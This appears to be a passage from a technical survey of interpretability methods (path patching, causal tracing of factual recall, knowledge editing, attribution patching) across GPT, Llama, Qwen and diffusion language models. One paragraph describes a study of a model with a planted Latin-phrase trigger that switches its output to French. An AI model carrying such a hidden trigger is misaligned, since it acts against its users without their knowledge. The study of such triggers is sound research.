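To find out what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens where patching changed the loss. One text mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk" by induction. The patched model is worse at induction, so it does better on "Jazz". But it does worse at predicting "Newport" when the name recurs. Induction doesn't explain this, because the words before the name need not be the same.

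They proposed that head 1.5 also does something they call parroting. It attends to earlier words that tend to recur, such as names, and makes them more likely whatever the preceding word is. To check this, they measured how much of the total effect the third version of the claim explained on two subsets of tokens. It explained about 76% where induction is useful (leaving 0.219 of 0.907 unexplained), but only 46% on repeated tokens, excluding the 200 most common ones (leaving 0.777 of 1.444 unexplained). Head 1.5 also attended to names such as "Brazil" from many different positions. When they added the paths that parroting needs, the claim explained 73.5% of the effect overall.

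A claim that includes more paths usually scores higher, and the claim that every path matters scores 100% by definition, so the rise from 28.2% to 73.5% is not strong evidence on its own. The large differences between additions are more convincing. The first refinement added 22 points for the values and 24 for the queries, but less than 3 for the keys. The scores measure only which paths matter, so the idea that head 1.5 parrots names depends on other evidence, from the two subsets and the attention patterns. About a quarter of the effect remains unexplained.

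### Noise or a different number

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also compared three ways to find the attention heads that use the number N in the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is from 0 to 100. GPT-2 usually completes the range with a somewhat larger number, and it favours round ones. They intervened on one head at a time in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, and measured the KL divergence from the original output. They replaced the head's input with the input from a prompt containing another number, added noise to N as in causal tracing, or set the head's output to zero. Using another number identified fewer heads than adding noise or zeroing the output.

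Heads 5.6 and 6.1 in GPT-2 small illustrate the difference. This table gives the probability that the model continues with a number of any kind:

| Heads that receive the changed input | Noise on N | Another number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that these two heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise destroys that information, so the model becomes less likely to continue with a number. Replacing 40 with 70 preserves the information. The bottom row fits this reading. When all heads received another number, the model continued with a number just as often, but its choice among numbers changed greatly (KL divergence 3.39). Noise changed that choice less (0.88) and mainly made the model stop producing numbers.

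A researcher who wants to know which heads use the value of N should therefore replace it with another number. It is harder to decide which of the maps better represents the model's mechanism. Noise and zeroing can push later heads outside their usual range, while substituting another number misses any head that responds to all numbers alike. Nobody can check the maps, because the true list of heads for this behaviour is unknown. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expect their map to be less distorted, but say they can't determine whether it is.

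In a larger model, the distortion varied greatly by layer. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a planted Latin phrase. They patched single components and hidden states, not paths. Restoring the last position's state at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when they had replaced the phrase with noise, but 47% when they had replaced it with common English words. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two results differed by only about three percentage points.

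### Paths that suffice and paths that are missing

A low unexplained effect shows that the chosen paths are enough to produce the behaviour, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote. If five identical components vote on the output, any three of them determine the result regardless of the other two. A claim that names only three voters therefore leaves nothing unexplained, and it looks better than the full list because it is shorter. They think something similar happens in real networks when several related signals feed into a function that levels off, because a strong subset of the signals can be enough to bring the function to its limit.

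Wang and colleagues had met this problem in GPT-2 small. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. To test for further omissions, they disabled the same set of heads K in both the circuit C and the full model M, and compared the resulting logit differences:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

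If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the circuit and the model should respond alike whichever heads are disabled. With none disabled, the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Disabling random sets or whole groups of heads also gave small gaps. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads matched the intact model even more closely, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but it was much easier to prove incomplete. Matching the model's performance is therefore a poor test of whether a circuit is complete.

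The choice of dataset also limits a claim. In the John and Mary sentences, only the wrong name is repeated. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an inserted sentence about John, the figure was 0.4%. They based this test on their circuit, so the circuit has some predictive value. However, the steering heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, which the original sentences could not have revealed.

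Paths can also cancel each other. Suppose f0(x) = −x on all the test inputs and the output is f0(x) + x, which is always 0. Replacing the input on one path changes the output, but replacing it on both does not, so the claim that neither path matters passes the test. The claim is reasonable for those inputs, but it fails on any input where f0 no longer cancels x.

Errors on different examples can cancel in a similar way. If patching raises the loss by 1 on one text and lowers it by 1 on another, the average loss stays the same although both predictions changed. The average unexplained effect avoids this by taking the absolute difference for each example before averaging. Wang and colleagues compared averages, so errors in opposite directions may have canceled out in their 87% figure.

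It is sometimes useful to let effects cancel between examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine asking a model which of two animals is bigger, and then which is smaller. A preference for the more common animal name helps on one question and hurts on the other, so its effect cancels when the losses are averaged. Comparing average losses therefore isolates the parts of the model that hold information about size.

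A further question is whether the effect measured for one head stays the same when an earlier head changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* tests this for a steering head A and a name mover B. With A′ and B′ for their replaced outputs and y for the logit difference, the change in B's effect is

[y(A′, B′) − y(A′, B)] − [y(A, B′) − y(A, B)]

Calculating the first bracket takes two runs that single-head patching generally doesn't include, because the researcher has to change A while setting B's output by hand. In the median experiment, changing the steering head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. Changes were also small in all eight sentence templates in a repetition on 24 new prompts. The steering heads therefore seem to work by changing what the name movers produce, with little influence on how later layers use it. The paper treats this result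 as exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

### Path patching in 2025 and 2026

The largest model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested in 2023 had 1.5 billion parameters. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 use models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial models.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) found a more abstract form of induction, in which attention heads carry an operation instead of a token. They gave Google's Gemma-2 9B false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". The model can learn from the examples to answer 7. The researchers used correct sums as the second prompt and traced the added 1 back from the output. At each false answer, some heads attend to the equals sign before it, much as a previous-token head would. At the final equals sign, later heads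 resembling induction heads attend to the false answers and raise the probability of a sum that is one too high.

When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of these later heads with those from correct sums, accuracy on the false sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the correct sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The researchers found similar groups of heads in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, although one group was weaker in Mistral.

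Other studies trace how models keep track of objects. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters short texts about objects in boxes, where two boxes swap contents. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used path patching on Gemma-2-2B and CodeLlama-13B because they take less compute to run than Llama-3.1-70B, which they studied mainly with probes.

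Computing time is a major reason that studies use small models, since a full search tests every earlier head against each receiver. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) cut this time by 60% to 93% by discarding unpromising heads before the search. It also found that circuits can be larger in larger models. For the John and Mary task, an automated form of path patching selected 21 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small but 193 of the 720 in GPT-2 Large, which makes the result harder to interpret.

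In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) scaled a looser version of the method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. They change a sender, record how the receiver responds, and insert that response into a clean run, but they also let all the components between the two respond to the change. A strong link therefore shows that the receiver depends on the sender, but not whether it does so directly or through other heads.

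Researchers have also applied path patching outside ordinary text generation. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) applies it to models including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model for images and text. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) uses it to trace the relevance scores of search models back through their attention heads.

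Some recent controls suggest caution about individual links between heads. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) studies the damage from storing activations at low precision. Restoring a single head to full precision helped induction for 10 of the top 12 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 11 of the top 12 in Qwen3-1.7B. But only one helpful link between heads stood out in Llama and three in Qwen, about as many as would be expected by chance.

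*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines how a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Some heads read the hinted letter, and others, called writers, pass on its influence. Freezing the writers also reduced the effect of patching three random heads from the same layers by more than half. The writers therefore pass on signals from many heads, so a strong path through them doesn't identify which heads read the hint.

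Circuits with different connections can also perform the same function. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used words of different frequencies to extract 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits.

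Makou and colleagues then compared two ways of scoring a circuit. The first keeps only the selected connections, while the second keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. The second method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it restores many routes that the search had rejected. A high score for a set of heads can therefore be very weak evidence that the proposed paths between them are right.

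## Repeating the trace in Qwen, DeepSeek and diffusion language models

If the early MLP site reflects how language models in general recall facts, it should also appear in models with other designs and training. Two later studies looked for it outside the GPT family. One covers Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and models that DeepSeek built from both. The other covers diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right.

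### Seventeen models and three tests

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe and colleagues traced five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen-2.5 models and four DeepSeek models, ranging from 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The DeepSeek models are versions of Qwen or Llama that DeepSeek trained further, so they share those models' architectures. The prompts were 100 CounterFact statements that the models completed correctly.

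The study began with causal tracing at the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the early MLP outputs had large effects, as in 2022. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built from a Qwen model of the same size, early attention outputs stood out, with the effect concentrated around layer 4. Choe and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all layers have equal effects and approaches 1 when a single layer has the whole effect. The coefficient does not measure the size of the effects, so four layers with effects of 1, 0, 0 and 0 points have a coefficient of 0.75, while four layers with 5 points each have one of 0.

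They then repeated the severing test, which restores a clean hidden state but holds either the attention or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. They severed the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the average indirect effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
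| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

In Qwen, severing the MLP outputs removed ten times as much of the effect as severing attention, and attention seemed to matter less than in GPT-2 XL. This contradicts the trace. Choe and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the severing test. They argue that when one layer is frozen, information can take another route through attention, whereas an MLP layer processes each position separately and provides no alternative route.

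So they used Geva and colleagues' sublayer knockout, with windows of five layers, and measured the damage with a looser version of the attributes rate. A token counted if its similarity to a word from the Wikipedia passages was at least 0.7, which accepts "laptop" for "computer" (0.71) but rejects "cinema" for "movie" (0.68). In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the share of related words fell sharply without the early MLP outputs. In the two Qwen-based models, it also fell sharply without the early attention outputs.

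Choe and colleagues conclude that early attention contributes more to recall than the MLP layers in Qwen-based models, and that these models store many of their facts in early attention. The evidence that attention contributes more is weak. Their appendix describes attention and MLP layers as contributing jointly across the Qwen family. Removing early attention also changes the input to every later MLP layer at that position, so a model that retrieves facts from its MLP layers could lose just as many related words.

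The results don't divide neatly by model family. Early attention had a marked effect in GPT-2 Large. In Llama-3.2-3B, the trace showed no clear attention effect at the last subject token, but knocking out early attention clearly impaired the model. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

### What severing can't detect

A more specific reason to distrust severing as a test of attention is that an attention layer may read from tokens that are still noisy. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", suppose an attention layer at "le" gathers information from "Space" and "Need". The severing experiment restores only the state at "le", so the layer gathers noise from the other two tokens whether or not the researcher severs it. Severing can remove only what the layer would have read from "le" itself. An MLP layer, however, reads only the state at "le", so severing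 removes its entire response to the clean state.

The comparison therefore favours MLP layers, which weakens some of the original evidence. Meng and colleagues attributed the early attention effect in GPT-J to assembling the name, and discounted it because severing attention hardly changed the result. If those attention layers do assemble the name, the severing test would not have detected their contribution.

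Assembling names can't fully explain the effect in Qwen, because the strong early attention effect remained when Choe and colleagues repeated the trace on 100 prompts with single-token subjects. They take this as a sign that the effect is intrinsic to the model, but it doesn't necessarily mean that attention stores facts. The noise is in the subject's embedding, and an attention head that reads its own position can write a copy of the token into the running sum. Restoring that head's clean output would bring the name back into the noisy run, and later layers could then look up the fact.

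### Possible causes of the Qwen pattern

Choe and colleagues also looked for a design feature that separates Qwen from the other models, without success:

- Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B have MLP layers of similar width (14,336 and 13,824), but only Qwen shows the attention pattern.
- Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 336 attention heads and Qwen-2.5-14B has 1,920. The Llama models and GPT-2 XL, which favour MLP layers, fall in between.
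- Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values.
- Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is much closer to Qwen's 152,000 than to GPT-2's 50,000, but its traces look like GPT-2's.

Depth doesn't explain the pattern either, although Meng and colleagues had suggested it for GPT-J. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, shows no clear attention effect, while the 48-layer Qwen model shows one. The remaining possible explanations are training data, training procedure or some combination of features, and comparing finished models can't separate these.

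Choe and colleagues recommend aiming knowledge edits at attention in Qwen-based models, but they did not test this. In GPT-J, which also has strong early attention effects, Meng and colleagues found that edits to attention worked considerably worse than edits to MLP layers. The diffusion study incidentally showed that MLP edits also work well in Qwen.

### Tracing a model that fills in masks

A masked diffusion model is trained to predict tokens that have been replaced by a mask token, using the words on both sides. The share of tokens masked in each text is random. To generate an answer, the model starts with a row of masks and fills them in over several steps, usually beginning where it is most confident. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Park and Jo compared two such models with left-to-right models of the same size. They paired LLaDA-8B, which was trained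 from scratch, with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, the model whose weights Dream was initialized from.

A diffusion model has no next token to score, so Park and Jo added eight mask tokens after each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first one. The number of masks matters because the subject's tokens can attend to them, and a row of masks resembles the start of ordinary generation. They used a single forward pass per run because, over several steps, a restored state would also influence everything the model filled in later, which would mix up the contributions of different layers. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, as in the 2022 study. All the traced answers were single tokens.

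The models also differ in confidence. On the traced facts, the correct answer had an average clean probability of 0.71 in Llama-3, 0.54 in LLaDA, 0.49 in Qwen2.5 and 0.45 in Dream. Averages of raw differences would favour the more confident models, so Park and Jo divided each fact's indirect effect by its total effect, as Hase and colleagues had done. A rise in probability from 0.05 to 0.25 is then 25% of the total effect if the clean probability is 0.85, but 50% if it is 0.45. The ratio becomes unstable when the noise removes little probability, so for their closest comparisons they left out facts with a clean probability below 0.1.

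### The same site with lower peaks

All four models have an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. The early site is more surprising in LLaDA than in GPT because LLaDA is a diffusion model. Every subject token can attend to all the others, not just the earlier ones, so the architecture gives the last one no special role.

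The peaks are much lower in the diffusion models, even when the models are equally confident. The table gives the highest average effect at the early site for facts in three ranges of clean probability:

| Clean probability | Llama-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

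Park and Jo infer that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Much of that spread may be across positions. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, restored the hidden states at all of the subject's tokens together in LLaDA. At most layers, restoring that layer alone recovered 70% to 90% of the lost probability. They masked the subject instead of adding noise, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if each token of a name holds a version of the whole name, restoring one token while the others stay corrupted will understate how much information the layer carries.

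Two other checks, knocking out MLP outputs and a gradient-based measure, ranked the layers in nearly the same order as the traces, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. Both covered only MLP outputs, so they can't show how much attention matters. That question is still open for Qwen2.5 and Dream, where Park and Jo also found a secondary effect from early attention. Dream probably inherited this effect from Qwen, and if so, the effect persisted despite the change to a different training objective and two-way attention.

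In three further pairs of models, five of the six models had their strongest early MLP effect at the last subject token. DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion model adapted from GPT-2 Medium, had its strongest at the first subject token. Edits to DiffuGPT-m still worked best at the last subject token, where 91% succeeded, compared with 62% at the first.

### Edits at the shared site

Park and Jo made the edits with MEMIT at the last subject token, in whichever four neighbouring layers worked best in trials. When they edited 500 CounterFact facts together, the generated text contained the new answer for 91% of edits in LLaDA, 97% in Dream, 99% in Llama-3 and 100% in Qwen2.5. On rephrased prompts, the rates for LLaDA and Dream fell to 56% and 51%. Constrained fine-tuning of LLaDA produced the new answer on 99% of the edited prompts but only 28% of the rephrased ones.

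Nearly all the new answers in CounterFact are single tokens. With longer answers from another dataset, KAMEL, the diffusion models fell far behind:

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama-3 | Qwen2.5 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 100% | 92% | – | 97% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 99% | 60% | 87% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 97% | 33% | 76% | 47% | 90% |
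| 4 | 89% | 95% | 27% | 73% | 34% | 80% |

The cause is that MEMIT optimized its new value only with every answer token masked. To write "Inter Miami", the model fills in one word first and then predicts the other with that word visible. When Park and Jo revealed one correct token by hand, between 33% and 53% of the edits that had worked with all answer tokens masked failed on the remaining tokens. In one failed edit, LLaDA wrote "dance" instead of "trance", getting only the second of two tokens right.

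The correction includes partly revealed answers in the optimization and still edits the same layers. It also uses more optimization steps, but those alone raised LLaDA's success on four-token answers to only 39%, compared with 73% for the full correction. Tracing the first answer token could not have detected this problem, because it arises only after the model has filled in that token.

### Differences due to architecture and to method

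One difference from GPT does follow from the architecture. GPT-2 XL can't attend to "is in downtown" when it processes "Needle", because the phrase comes later, but LLaDA can. When Guo and colleagues restored one layer at a time, attention in LLaDA's first layer recovered about 23% of the lost probability, while no single MLP layer recovered more than about 3%. They then restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in that first layer. Attending only to the words for the relation preserved 84% of the attention effect, while attending only to the subject's own tokens preserved 21%.

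So the early MLP layers in LLaDA seem to receive the landmark together with the question about it. Together, the next eight MLP layers recovered 78%, or 94% with the first attention layer added. Consistent with this, when Guo and colleagues fitted an edit to versions of the sentence with parts of the relation masked, success on rephrased prompts rose from 54% to 68% in LLaDA and from 72% to 99% in Dream. The diffusion models have the same early site as GPT, but the computation there is probably different.

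However, two-way attention did not make edits work in both directions. An ordinary edit to LLaDA changed accuracy on reversed questions only from 22.4% to 22.5%. Accuracy rose to 42% only when the researchers also wrote the reverse association into the weights.

The evidence that Qwen's early attention is special is weaker, because changing the method can produce a similar effect in another model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) repeats the 2022 trace but replaces the subject with constant values chosen to harm the model's predictions as little as possible. Attention at the subject tokens had only slight effects with Gaussian noise, but attention in layers 0 to 5 had strongly positive effects with the constants.

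The results may also depend on how effects are measured. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, used a gradient approximation to patching, measured the KL divergence of the output, and looked at all the tokens of an entity's name. They found both early attention and early MLP effects in every text model they tested, including Llama models, where Choe and colleagues had mainly found MLP effects at the last subject token. Their scores don't distinguish effects that help the answer from effects that hurt it, which could make attention look more important.

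Still, Choe and colleagues and Park and Jo each ran Llama and Qwen through the same procedure, and both found that early attention mattered more in Qwen, so the difference between the two families is probably real. It is much less certain that attention matters more than the MLP layers in Qwen, because the two studies disagree and used different model sizes, facts and scales.

The effect at the last subject token is the least consistent part of the GPT pattern. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) patched windows of ten MLP layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and again found positive effects in layers 0 to 10. But in names of drug groups, the middle tokens had much larger effects than the last one. This resembles the "Windows Media Player" case in GPT-2 XL, where the model could name the company before it reached the end of the product's name.

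A model can also fail to use the early site if it identifies the subject too late. Venhoff and colleagues gave models a picture of a glacier, for example, and asked which country it is in. Gemma-3-12B and the vision version of Qwen2.5-7B used the same two sites for pictures as for names. In three LLaVA models, which attach an image encoder to a Llama model, only the late site was active. Probes could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle layers on, after the early MLP layers had run. The researchers then took questions that the text model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not. Inserting the text model's early MLP outputs into the LLaVA model corrected 35% of these answers on average, compared with 16% when they were inserted at random positions.

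## Tracing many components at once

Most experiments so far change one component at a time, or a block of neighbouring layers chosen in advance. If an answer depends on the combination of an attention head in layer 3 and the MLP in layer 20 at another token, a map of single effects may show nothing at either place. Restoring both would reveal the effect, but researchers would need to know in advance which two to try.

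### Effects that appear only in combination

In the AND circuit, restoring either component alone has no effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove how joint effects relate to single ones in general. For two components,

joint effect of A and B = effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B

With more components, every group of two or more can have its own interaction. Ten components have ten single effects and 1,013 possible interactions. Patching the components one at a time measures only the single effects.

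Patching one component at a time underestimates the importance of some heads in the circuit for the John and Mary sentences. Damaging one backup head has little effect because these heads matter mainly when the name movers are disabled. Restoring one of the heads that detect the repeated name also has little effect, because the later heads that use its signal are still corrupted. Damaging and restoring can therefore rank the same heads very differently. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 in GPT-2 small for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word. It was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium for the John and Mary sentences, with unrelated names in the second prompt.

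Some sets of components interact only weakly. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) fits a regression to the effects of patching three groups of heads in different combinations. Adding the groups' separate effects explains 57.2% of the variance, and including every interaction raises this only to 57.8%. Vig and colleagues had also found that the combined effect of attention heads is close to the sum of their separate effects. For a new task, though, a researcher can only find out how strongly components interact by patching them together.

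### The number of runs

A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 480 hidden states. With ten noise samples per state, one map takes 4,800 restored runs. There are 480 × 479 / 2, or 114,960, pairs of states. The last column is based on 1,000 runs a minute, about the speed of Arora's notebook on the Space Needle prompt.

| States restored together | Possible sets | Runs with ten noise samples | Time |
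|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 4,800 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 114,960 | 1,149,600 | 19 hours |
| 3 | 18,316,960 | 183,169,600 | 127 days |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 3 trillion years |

These figures are for one prompt, and an average needs hundreds of prompts. Smaller components require more computation, even when patched one at a time, because there are more of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Patching each activation would take a separate forward pass.

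### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces these separate runs with a calculation. Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one activation a, and let a′ be the value that a patch would insert. A Taylor expansion gives the effect of the patch as

M(a′) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a) + higher terms

The gradient ∇M(a) is the rate at which M changes with each number in a, and H contains the second derivatives, which describe how that rate itself changes. If the patch is small, or M is close to a straight line between a and a′, the first term dominates. Attribution patching keeps only that term:

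estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

If a patch changes an activation by (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (2, 1), the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8.

This estimate takes less compute because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, gives the gradient for every activation in the network in a single backward pass. Two forward passes supply the values of a and a′, so three passes are enough to estimate the effects of all the patches for a pair of prompts. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda works through the example of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Patching each of its 1,200 heads at each position would take 120,000 runs, while the three passes take about as much compute as four forward passes, a 30,000-fold reduction. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same estimate to the connections between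 components and removed the least important ones to find circuits.

Nanda found that the approximation works decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for large ones, such as a whole hidden state. It is therefore least reliable on the grid of 480 hidden states that the 2022 traces use.

Attention shows how the estimate can fail. If only one attention score s varies, the weight on that position is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a curve that flattens out near 0 and near 1. Suppose M equals this weight:

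| Score before the patch | Score after | True change in weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −2 | 6 | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.498 | 1.500 |

In the first row, the head starts with 99.8% of its attention on the position. The curve is almost flat there, so the gradient is close to zero, and the estimate misses the effect of a patch that removes nearly all of that attention. The reverse patch starts where the curve is steeper, and its estimate happens to be accurate.

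### Corrections to the estimate

Kramár and colleagues identified this saturation as one of two main reasons attribution patching misses important components. To fix it, they recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the computation after the attention weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

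The second reason is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the measure by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the decrease by 10%, at 0.99, the estimated effect falls to 0.01. To make such errors less likely, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. The version with both corrections is called AtP\*.

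They tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Both versions found the most important components with fewer forward passes than the alternatives, which included patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components. They judged the ranking, not the size of the estimates, because they planned to check the top candidates with real patches. They also patched random subsets of the remaining components to look for any that the ranking had missed. This check relies on effects roughly adding up, so it could miss components that matter only together.

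Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the remaining error comes from the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the component's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with that of the whole network (0.04). They therefore estimate the second term of the expansion for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass per component. If the patch is large, they divide it into steps and re-estimate the term at each one.

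In the first row of the attention example, adding the second term changes the estimate only from −0.020 to −0.098. Four steps give −0.95, close to the true −0.878. The results in real models vary by task. This table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
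|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

For facts, the error stays around 50% even with five steps. The corruption in this case replaces one token with a random one, which may change the activations more than swapping two names does. With errors this large, the estimates can help choose which heads to patch but can't replace patching them.

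Another approach, Guided-AP, measures the effects of some patches exactly and uses them to correct the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They patch 256 neurons in a layer, some chosen as a representative sample and the rest because their estimates are largest. They then add the sample's median error to every estimate they haven't checked. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%, with exact patches for 1% of the neurons in each tested layer.

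They warn that accurate estimates of each component's effect don't guarantee that a set of components is a faithful circuit. In the AND circuit, which amounts to the product A × B, restoring either component alone has no effect, so an estimate of 0 for each would be accurate, yet restoring both brings back the output. Zhang and Wang's correction could include such interactions, but calculating them for every pair would again require computation that grows with the square of the number of components.

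Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, avoid listing the pairs by updating the estimates as they go. They change the activations of a small set of neurons in the attention heads, recompute the gradients with those changes in place, and then revise the set. For example, the gradient of A × B with respect to B becomes positive once A is above 0. When they instead selected neurons in one pass, for translating English words into French in Llama 3.2 3B, some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimated benefit lowered the correct answer's logit. With the updates, 1 to 64 neurons were usually enough to make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt.

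### A search over sets of components

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns the choice of components into an optimization problem. The paper uses "causal tracing" in the broad sense. Its method inserts states from a changed prompt into a run on the original prompt, so it looks for the set of components that changes the output most, rather than the set that best restores an answer.

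Number the components from 1 to N, and let mᵢ be 1 if the researcher patches component i and 0 if not. For a dataset D and a limit of S components, the problem is to

maximize ℓ(D, m) subject to m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N ≤ S

For gender bias, ℓ is the measure Vig and colleagues used, the proportional change in the ratio of two continuations' probabilities. Even a small model has too many sets of heads to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and there are about 5 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 28 of them.

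Yan and colleagues let each mᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. If hᵢ is the output that component i would compute in the patched run and hᵢ′ is its output on the changed prompt, the component passes on the mixture

(1 − mᵢ) hᵢ + mᵢ hᵢ′

The measure now changes smoothly with m, so gradient descent can search for a good set. It minimizes

1 / (1 + ℓ(D, m)) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The first term falls as the effect grows, and stays in a manageable range even if ℓ reaches the millions. The second term favours small sets. The third is largest when mᵢ is 0.5 and is zero when mᵢ is 0 or 1, so it discourages half-patched components. All the mᵢ start at 0.5, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ increase during the search. After each pass through the data, the algorithm selects the components with mᵢ above 0.5, and it stops once it selects S or fewer.

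This search is closely related to attribution patching, because the gradient of ℓ with respect to mᵢ is exactly the attribution-patching estimate for component i when every mᵢ is 0. The search recomputes the gradient with many components already partly patched, so it can respond to interactions among them. Yan and colleagues call the method PGB-CT, for Penalized Gradient-Based Causal Tracing.

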